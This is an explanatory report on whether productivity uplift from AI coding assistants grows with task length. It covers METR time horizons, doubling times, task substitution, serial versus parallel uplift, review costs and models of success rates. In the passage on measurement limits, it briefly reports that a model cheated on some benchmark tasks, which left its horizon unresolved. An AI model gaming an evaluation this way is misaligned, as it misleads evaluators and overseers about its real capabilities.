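# Does the productivity gain from AI coding assistants grow with task length, and how fast is it doubling?

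## What uplift, task length and doubling time mean

AI coding assistants are programs, built on large language models, that write, run and correct software at a programmer's request. The jobs they can finish on their own, measured by how long a programmer would take, have grown much longer. This report asks whether the programmer's own speed-up grows as well, and how fast. It might be expected to grow, since a tool that takes over a day's work ought to save more time than one that takes over ten minutes of it. Researchers measure job length and speed-up separately, with different people and different tasks, and both kinds of figure are easy to misread.

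### Uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a worker's speed or output. An uplift of 1x means no effect, 2x means twice as fast, and anything below 1x is a slowdown. In studies that time people at work, uplift is the time the work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI.

Many studies report percentages instead, and a percentage change in time differs from the resulting percentage change in speed. If programmers need 19% more time with AI, their uplift is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x, so their speed falls by 16%. If they need half the time, their uplift is 2x. A 100% gain in output is also 2x, and a 200% gain is 3x.

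| Reported result | Uplift | Uplift minus 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19% more time | 0.84x | −0.16 |
| No change | 1x | 0 |
| 20% less time | 1.25x | 0.25 |
| Half the time | 2x | 1 |
| 100% more output | 2x | 1 |
| 80% less time | 5x | 4 |
| 90% less time | 10x | 9 |

Going from 80% to 90% of time saved looks like a modest improvement, yet it doubles the uplift.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot whose results can be converted into an uplift figure. Researchers randomly assigned participants one of two models from the AI company Anthropic, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is an uplift of about 1.8x (8 ÷ 4.4). This is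 the uplift of the newer assistant over the older one. The pilot did not measure uplift over working with no AI. An uplift figure means little without the baseline and the quantity being multiplied: speed on one task, the amount of code, its value, or a company's research progress.

The right-hand column of the table shows excess uplift, which is uplift minus 1, or the part of the speed-up that AI adds. A programmer at 1.5x has an excess uplift of 0.5, and one at 3x has 2. Forecasters extrapolate excess uplift rather than uplift itself.

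### Task length and time horizon

Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do a task without AI. It does not depend on how long the AI runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

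The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because the problems could be split among a thousand workers. METR means something more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

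An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues, working at METR, measured it in this way:

1. They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, from one-second decisions to projects of 30 hours, all of which a computer could score.
2. They paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks without AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks with no human attempts, the researchers estimated the time.
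3. They ran each AI model about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. Where a task had a continuous score, they set the pass mark at roughly human performance.
4. For each model they fitted a curve that gives the chance of success as a function of the logarithm of task length.
5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one. If *t* is the length of the task, *h* the model's 50% horizon and *β* a number that sets how steeply success falls away, the chance of success is

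p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t/h* is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of *β*, so a model that "can do" day-long tasks in this sense fails half of them. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t/h)^β equals one quarter. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A fivefold gap corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86, which means that success falls quite gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed at about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour ones.

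The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

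Task length depends heavily on who does the task. The professionals whose times set the task lengths were new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. On some real jobs from METR's own code base, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. By that ratio, a job that takes a newcomer two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. This is a large complication for uplift, because the programmer whose speed-up is in question is often a maintainer.

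### The trend in horizons

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

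That seven-month figure is out of date. o3 was already above the trend line, and in August 2025 *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early that year, reports a doubling time on the new suite of four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for models from 2025 alone. The essay's middle value of 3.5 months means growth of about 10x a year, compared with 3.3x for a seven-month doubling time.

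Newer models then began to exceed the range that the test could measure reliably. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a jump from about five hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours on the second figure. The suite had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only estimates of the human time. By May METR had added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 11.3 hours if the cheating runs are counted as failures, about 71 if they are left out, and more than 270 if they are counted as successes.

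METR responded to this problem with a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which was published on November 20 and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that the horizon is now about one working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind the new figures are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a test task.

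METR's doubling time looks more reliable than its time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, which the original method ignores. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

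Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian estimated how difficulty changes with task length, without assuming a straight-line relationship. Difficulty barely rises between two minutes and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

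The most serious doubt is whether METR's tasks represent everyday work. The original suite consists of self-contained jobs with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and much paid work has none of these. The November update included a few tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' results on that task useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google released on their internal work. At 80% success, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also found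 that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months at one company is weak evidence about a growth rate, but the stability ErnestScribbler found on METR's own tasks may not carry over to everyday work.

### Doubling time

A doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. It equals the time between two measurements divided by the number of doublings between them, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later value to the earlier one.

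Suppose a team's uplift rises from 1.5x to 3x in six months. Uplift has doubled once, so its doubling time is six months. Excess uplift, which is uplift minus 1, has risen from 0.5 to 2. That is two doublings, so its doubling time is three months. A claim that "uplift doubles every three months" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which quantity they mean. The difference shrinks at high values. When uplift rises from 20x to 40x, excess uplift rises from 19 to 39, which is slightly more than one doubling.

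Subtracting the 1 makes sense because uplift is 1x, not zero, when AI does nothing. If an exponential curve is fitted to uplift itself and extended back in time, it soon drops below 1x, which implies that weaker assistants slowed everyone down. An exponential curve for excess uplift shrinks towards zero instead, so uplift approaches 1x. However, this curve can't represent a measured slowdown, because a negative excess uplift such as −0.16 stays negative however many times it doubles.

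Going from a ten-minute horizon to an eight-hour one is a factor of 48, or about 5.6 doublings. That takes 39 months at the pace Kwa and colleagues measured, or 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If excess uplift grew in strict proportion to the horizon, a programmer who had an uplift of 1.1x from an assistant with a ten-minute horizon would have 5.8x from one with an eight-hour horizon. The definitions don't require uplift to grow this way, because a horizon measures whether AI succeeds alone at a self-contained task, while uplift depends on all of the programmer's time, including the hours spent explaining the job, checking the result and doing the work AI cannot do.

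The question became pressing in August 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed how it predicts the automation of coding. The group had relied on METR's horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saw two large weaknesses in that approach: nobody knows what horizon, if any, would amount to full automation, and people disagree strongly about whether the growth of horizons will itself speed up. They now prefer to estimate the doubling time of excess uplift and extend the trend until uplift is so high that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. In the simplest such forecast, the time until automation is the number of doublings remaining multiplied by the doubling time. All else equal, someone who assumes a doubling time of three months will therefore expect automation in half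 the time that an assumption of six months would give.

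## Speed, output, value and progress: what an uplift figure measures

Published uplift figures do not all multiply the same thing. Five different quantities go by the name:

- old-task uplift: how much faster AI makes the tasks people did before they had it
- new-task uplift: how much faster AI makes the tasks they do now
- value uplift: how much more their work is worth, whatever tasks they choose
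- labour uplift: how much faster a company's staff would have to work, or how many more of them it would need, to do equally well without AI
- research speed-up: how much faster the company's research advances as a whole, which also depends on its computing power

For the same people in the same week, these can differ several times over.

### Task substitution

When AI makes some tasks cheap, people do more of them, so the work they do with AI differs from the work they would have done without it. This is task substitution. METR (2026), in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, separates the two sets of tasks and compares how long each takes with and without AI:

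old-task uplift = time for the old tasks without AI ÷ time for the old tasks with AI

new-task uplift = time for the new tasks without AI ÷ time for the new tasks with AI

The new tasks include any work people still do by hand. Value uplift is the value of what a person produces with AI divided by the value of what they produce without it, when they choose their tasks freely in both cases.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A programmer works 40 hours a week on two kinds of task, changes to the company's product and small internal tools such as dashboards. The company has a use for only eight new tools a week.

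| | Product change | Internal tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time without AI | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| Time with AI | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Value of each | 10 points | 5 points |
| Number per week before AI | 8 | 0 |
| Number per week with AI | 8 | 8 |

Without AI, an hour spent on product changes produces 2 points and an hour spent making tools produces a quarter of a point, so the programmer makes no tools. With AI, an hour spent making tools produces 5 points and an hour spent on product changes produces 2.5. The programmer therefore makes all eight tools in eight hours and spends the other 32 hours on product changes.

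The old tasks, eight product changes, took 40 hours and now take 32, so old-task uplift is 1.25x. The new tasks take 40 hours and would have taken 200 by hand (40 for the product changes and 160 for the tools), so new-task uplift is 5x. The week's output has risen from 80 points to 120, so value uplift is 1.5x. If asked how long last week's work would have taken without AI, the programmer could truthfully answer "five weeks", though the work is worth only 50% more than a week's work was before. The gap is even wider in excess uplift, which is 0.25 on the old tasks, 0.5 in value and 4 on the new tasks.

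New-task uplift overstates the gain because the programmer would never have spent 160 hours on small tools without AI. Old-task uplift understates it because it leaves those tools out. METR shows that value uplift lies between the two under fairly simple assumptions, one of which is that doubling a person's output doubles its total value. With AI, people could keep their old mix of tasks and do more of it, which would raise value by exactly the old-task uplift. If they switch to another mix, it must be worth at least as much, so value uplift can't be smaller than old-task uplift. Without AI, they could have done a scaled-down version of the new mix, worth less by a factor equal to the new-task uplift. They preferred the old mix, so value uplift can't be larger than new-task uplift. The argument comes from the economics of price indices, where comparing the cost of a shopping basket before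 and after a price change gives one bound on the true change in the cost of living if the basket is from before the change, and the other bound if it is from after.

It also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose whatever produces the most value. Programmers who misjudge the help they get, or who spend time now learning a tool that will help them later, can fall outside the range. METR accepts that new-task uplift could even be lower than old-task uplift.

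*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to METR's note, explains that value uplift also has more than one definition. One compares the value of a week's output with and without AI, as above, and another compares the time needed to produce the same value. With AI, the invented programmer could match the old 80 points in 24 hours instead of 40 by making eight tools and four product changes, so the second definition gives 1.67x (40 ÷ 24) where the first gives 1.5x. The two would agree if doubling all outputs doubled total value, but here a ninth tool is worth nothing.

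### Cadillac tasks

Tom Cunningham uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the model Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier tools had also reduced the work involved, but not enough to make the apps worth building. An app that would have taken months now took minutes, yet the gain in value was modest. He had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were worth little compared with the time they took. For tasks like these, new-task uplift can exceed value uplift by any factor.

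The value of a Cadillac task is hard to determine from timing data. In the invented example, a tool must be worth at least 2.5 points, which is what an hour of product changes would bring with AI, or the programmer would not make it. It can be worth at most 40 points, or the programmer would have been making tools by hand before AI. The timesheet is the same for any value in that range, so value uplift could be anywhere from the old-task uplift of 1.25x (at 2.5 points per tool) to the new-task uplift of 5x (at 40 points).

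Kwa, a METR researcher, uses the lower limit to argue that barely useful code still has some value. People at METR use AI to write code they would never write by hand, such as code to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, or to redo all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Most of them get less than a 25x speed-up on such code. If they are choosing sensibly, an amount that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least one twenty-fifth as much as an hour's worth of the least valuable core code they would have written themselves.

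Substitution can also go unnoticed within a single category of work. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, cuts the time for individual tasks by about 80%, a 5x uplift. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Anthropic applied these savings to a standard list of occupational tasks. This resembles an old-task calculation and so should give an underestimate, but METR thinks the result is probably too high. People may spend the same share of their day on memos as before but ask for more of the kinds that Claude writes quickly, in which case a 5x uplift on those memos would not necessarily apply to the ones they used to write.

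Workers report more speed than value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate of speed uplift was 3x, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR was surprised that the gap was not larger. It had in mind cases like an academic who spends a tenth of the working week building a small website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the academic's new-task uplift is 3.9x (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), but the website may do little for the research. Respondents may have taken on fewer such tasks than METR supposed, or some may have been thinking of value when they estimated speed.

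An experimenter can prevent substitution by giving everyone the same task, as METR did in its pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. But the result still depends on whether people would have done the chosen task without AI. METR suspects that the tasks in its 2025 trials with software developers fell between the mix people worked on before AI and the mix they work on with it.

Counting output instead of timing it does not solve the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Some of the extra code is probably barely useful, and some may just be wordier. Kwa notes that developers in METR's early-2025 trial added roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. The share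 of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate so much low-value code.

### Serial and parallel labour uplift

When value can't be counted directly, labour uplift measures it by how much extra labour a company would need to make up for losing AI. That labour can take two forms. Serial uplift is the factor by which the existing staff would have to speed up in everything they do. Parallel uplift is the factor by which the workforce would have to grow, if the new people had the same skills and knowledge as the current staff and worked at normal speed.

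Extra people are worth less than extra speed because they have to coordinate and some work has to happen in order. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of extra engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they must find, build and test improvements over several rounds. A claim of 10x serial uplift is therefore much stronger than a claim of 10x parallel uplift. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares serial uplift of 10x to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people.

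In the invented example, the programmer's week is worth 120 points with AI and 80 without. To make up the missing 40 points without AI, the programmer would need to work 1.5 times as fast, assuming the company can use the additional product changes. That is a serial uplift of 1.5x. If the company added programmers instead, and each contributed half as much as the first, it would need one more, so the same benefit would count as a parallel uplift of 2x.

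Survey respondents may not distinguish between these measures. METR asked respondents how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. It expected higher answers to the second question because dividing up work adds overhead, but the answers were not clearly higher.

### What Anthropic's "4x" could mean

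In April 2026 Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanied the model, reported a productivity uplift of about 4x from a staff survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes four things that such a claim could mean:

- Serial labour acceleration: AI is as useful as having everyone at the company work four times as fast.
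- Parallel labour acceleration: AI is as useful as having four times as many staff.
- Current work acceleration: last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is new-task uplift.
- Fraction of work done by AI: AI does some large share of the work, such as 75% of the lines of code. There is no reliable way to convert this into any of the others.

Redwood Research's test for the serial reading of a 4x uplift is whether Anthropic would be indifferent between its current staff with AI and a technical staff without AI who could do four hours of work in every hour. The faster staff wouldn't burn out or do worse work, and they would be faster at meetings, reading and thinking as well as at coding. If the company would much prefer the faster staff, its serial uplift is below 4x.

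Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic would pass this test. Its own guess, which it called low-confidence, was a serial uplift of about 1.55x across all work and 1.75x for research engineering alone. If it came to believe that serial uplift was 4x, it would cut its median time to an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years. Automated Coder is the AI Futures Project's milestone for the full automation of coding.

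The indifference test also has a weakness, which a reader pointed out in a comment on Redwood Research's post. Staff who worked four times as fast without AI would still find it time-consuming to write code by hand, so they would write less of it than people with AI do and spend more of their time on other things. Managers would have to compare two companies doing different work, only one of which they have seen. Even so, the test allows for task substitution, whereas asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI does not.

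Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later clarified that staff had estimated their output compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. That wording rules out the most obvious Cadillac tasks, so the 4x is not just uplift on new tasks. The figure could still reflect substitution within a project, as with the memos, and overestimation. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, but maintained that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

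### From labour uplift to the pace of research

Even a true serial uplift of 4x would speed up an AI company's research by less than 4x, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not increase the supply of chips as much as it speeds up the staff. Redwood Research assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, 4x labour makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓). The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress about 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

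By the same formula, a company needs a serial uplift of about 5.3x to double its overall pace. Kwa's figure is about 3.5x because he applies the formula only to research and development, without averaging in the growth of training runs. Cotra estimates 4x to 9x, and perhaps 10x after several months at the faster pace, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's system card implied that doubling progress would take far more, roughly ten times the uplift the company had observed, or about 40x if one takes the survey literally. Redwood Research doubted that this could be right if the survey figure meant anything like serial uplift.

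Inferring labour uplift from the pace of research is no easier than the reverse. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

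Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that AI's share is 80%. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. If that is right, the labour uplift behind a given research speed-up is also smaller than Cotra's calculation suggests, because the extra compute accounts for part of the speed-up.

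### Why longer tasks widen the gaps

In an example from METR's note, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to code). AI speeds up only the pull requests, by a factor *s*, and the value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. An equal split of time remains the best choice with AI. Old-task uplift is then 2 ÷ (1 + 1/s), value uplift is √s, and new-task uplift is (1 + s) ÷ 2. METR works out the 2x and 5x cases, and the other rows follow from the same formulas.

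| Speed-up on pull requests | Old-task uplift | Value uplift | New-task uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 20x | 1.90x | 4.47x | 10.5x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 10x | 50.5x |

A survey's choice of measure hardly matters at a 2x speed-up, but at 100x the highest measure is about 25 times the lowest. Old-task uplift always stays below 2x because documents took up half the old day and AI does not help with them, while new-task uplift has no limit. The value column assumes that the engineer always has a good use for more pull requests, and it would be lower if the additional ones were mostly Cadillac tasks.

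Speed-ups of 20x or 100x are most likely on long automated tasks. If an assistant completes a job that would take a person 40 hours, and the programmer spends one hour explaining and checking it, the speed-up on that job is 40x. People were also most likely to leave long jobs undone. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Even if that engineer had done nothing else all month, the new-task uplift would be about 48x. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic counts them among the work that would not otherwise have happened, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

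Epoch AI found a similar pattern in the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of changes, by this estimate, on 8% of the days they worked, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

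Programmers can also run several assistants at once, so each hour of their own time produces work that would have taken more hours by hand. METR (2026) examined records of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated time savings of 1.5x to 13x on the tasks where they used it. METR suggested that running more assistants at once may have contributed to the higher figures, and judged that the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

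New-task uplift will therefore tend to rise as time horizons lengthen, even if the value of the work hardly changes. A doubling time fitted to people's answers about their current work may partly reflect how quickly they are taking on tasks they used to skip.

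## Why uplift on a single task should first rise and then fall with its length

Task substitution makes it hard to say how much more a programmer achieves in a week with AI. With a single task that someone has to do anyway, the question is simpler: does AI save a larger share of the time when the task is longer? The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Explaining a task to an AI assistant takes about the same time however long the task is.
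2. On a longer task, this fixed cost is small compared with the work saved.
3. Checking the result takes less time than doing the work.
4. The AI succeeds.

Suppose that instructions take five minutes, checking takes a tenth of the time the task would take by hand, and the AI never fails. A ten-minute task then takes six minutes (1.7x uplift), and an eight-hour task takes 53 minutes (9.1x). Uplift rises with task length towards 10x, the limit set by checking time. The second premise is arithmetic, but the other three are claims about people and AI systems, and they are less certain for long tasks than for short ones.

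### Instructions and checking

Five minutes may be enough to explain a small bug fix, but a month-long project needs a longer brief. The argument still holds if the brief grows much more slowly than the job, as it sometimes does. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering, Ryan Greenblatt describes spending one to two hours on guidance for large projects. AI then did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. Instructions probably take longer to write when a maintainer has the necessary knowledge but nobody has written it down.

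Checking usually takes longer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, divides the time a task takes with AI into specifying it, waiting, checking and repairing. Even if the AI's work never needed repairs, the first three would still take time, so uplift can't exceed the time the task takes by hand divided by the time those three take.

OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, shows how much review and rework can reduce uplift. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) added the time an expert needs to review the output and redo whatever fails. With that time included, Lijo reports an uplift of only 1.12x to 1.39x from GPT-5. Newer models fail less often, but Lijo calculates that review time alone would have limited GPT-5 to 3.6x even if all its work had been good, which implies that review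 took about 28% as long as doing the work by hand.

People can also save time by not checking the AI's work. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use AI to write a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, an uplift of 2.6x. The other reads the draft, is satisfied with it and finishes in six minutes, an uplift of 15x, but leaves both errors in the brief. A study that timed the analysts without auditing their work would measure a larger gain for the careless one.

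Checking time may grow faster than task length. Lijo models checking as a search in which the worker finds an error, if there is one, after κ minutes on average. A worker who knows that the draft has a chance *q* of being wrong should check for

κ × ln(q/q†) minutes

where *q†* is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example κ is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and a missed error costs ten hours, which makes *q†* about 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of being wrong then deserves about 12 minutes of checking, and one with a 50% chance deserves about 20. Since AI fails more often on longer tasks, they call for more checking on this ground alone, and κ is presumably larger too when there is more to read.

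Pull request records are consistent with this, though they measure it poorly. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents. Of these, 28.3% merged instantly, while a minority needed a great deal of review, which could be predicted well from the size of the change and the types of file involved. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Pull requests from Copilot and Claude took longer to merge than those from other agents, plausibly because developers gave them larger and more complex changes.

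Merge times and comment counts don't show how many minutes a reviewer spent, and neither does *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of reviewers. Its respondents changed which checks they relied on for AI-written code, but did not report using more kinds of check. They sometimes had to reconstruct evidence that the code worked because the pull request didn't include it.

### Why success falls with length

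The fourth premise is the weakest, because AI models succeed less often on longer tasks. There are two simple explanations of how success declines.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treats a long task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute of work, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. If the hazard is constant, the chance of success on a task of *t* minutes is

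p = 2^(−t/H)

where *H* is the 50% horizon. The horizon is then a half-life: the AI succeeds at half of tasks of length *H*, a quarter of tasks twice as long and an eighth of tasks three times as long. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon.

Jacob Hilton's rival account, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, assumes that the hardest part of a task decides the outcome. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to include a very hard one. Hilton imagines drawing random numbers for both sides, with more draws for a longer task and more draws for a more capable AI. The AI succeeds if the highest number of all is one of its own. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the AI's chance of success is its share of the draws. If the task's draws are proportional to its length, this gives

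p = H/(H + t)

This is METR's logistic curve with the slope *β* set to 1. Hilton compared the prediction with METR's data and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for the AI models. Most were slightly below 1, as one would expect if the measured task lengths were noisy.

Hilton regards both accounts as incomplete. A constant hazard leaves out the AI's ability to recover from small mistakes, and the hardest-part account leaves out failures on easier parts. Ord himself called the constant hazard a first approximation, and gave it up in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The new evidence came from Gus Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change. Its formula can be written as

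p = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

A *k* of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower *k* means it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

The three formulas give these chances of success:

| Task length | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) | Hardest part decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| One quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 80% |
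| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

The data provide little evidence about which curve is right at high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, although the two fit about equally well. AI models also fail a few very easy tasks, which distorts the fit everywhere else. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test in which an analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved the model's record, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

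Even the declining hazard may be an artefact. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves like METR's could arise even if every task had a constant hazard, provided some tasks were harder than others. Agents would tend to fail the hard tasks early, so the average hazard among the remaining tasks would fall.

Zhao also tested whether the same steps become harder when they belong to a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. A further experiment showed that most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When the model was given the second half as a new task, with the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. It is unknown whether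 coding agents behave the same way on real software, but the result suggests a reason to divide long jobs at points where someone can check the work so far.

### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how these effects combine. For a task that takes *t* minutes by hand and an AI with a 50% horizon of *H* minutes, let

time with AI = 5 + 0.1t + t × t/(t + H)

The first term is the time spent giving instructions, and the second is the time spent on review. The third is the chance of failure, which is t/(t + H) on Hilton's account, multiplied by the time needed to redo the task by hand. The GDPval calculation has a similar structure. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and the formula assumes that review catches every failure and that the programmer does other useful work while the AI runs.

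| Task length | Uplift with a 2-hour horizon | Uplift with a 16-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 1.5x | 1.6x |
| 31 minutes | 2.1x (peak) | 3.4x |
| 75 minutes | 1.8x | 4.2x (peak) |
| 2 hours | 1.6x | 4.0x |
| 8 hours | 1.1x | 2.3x |
| 40 hours | 0.95x | 1.2x |

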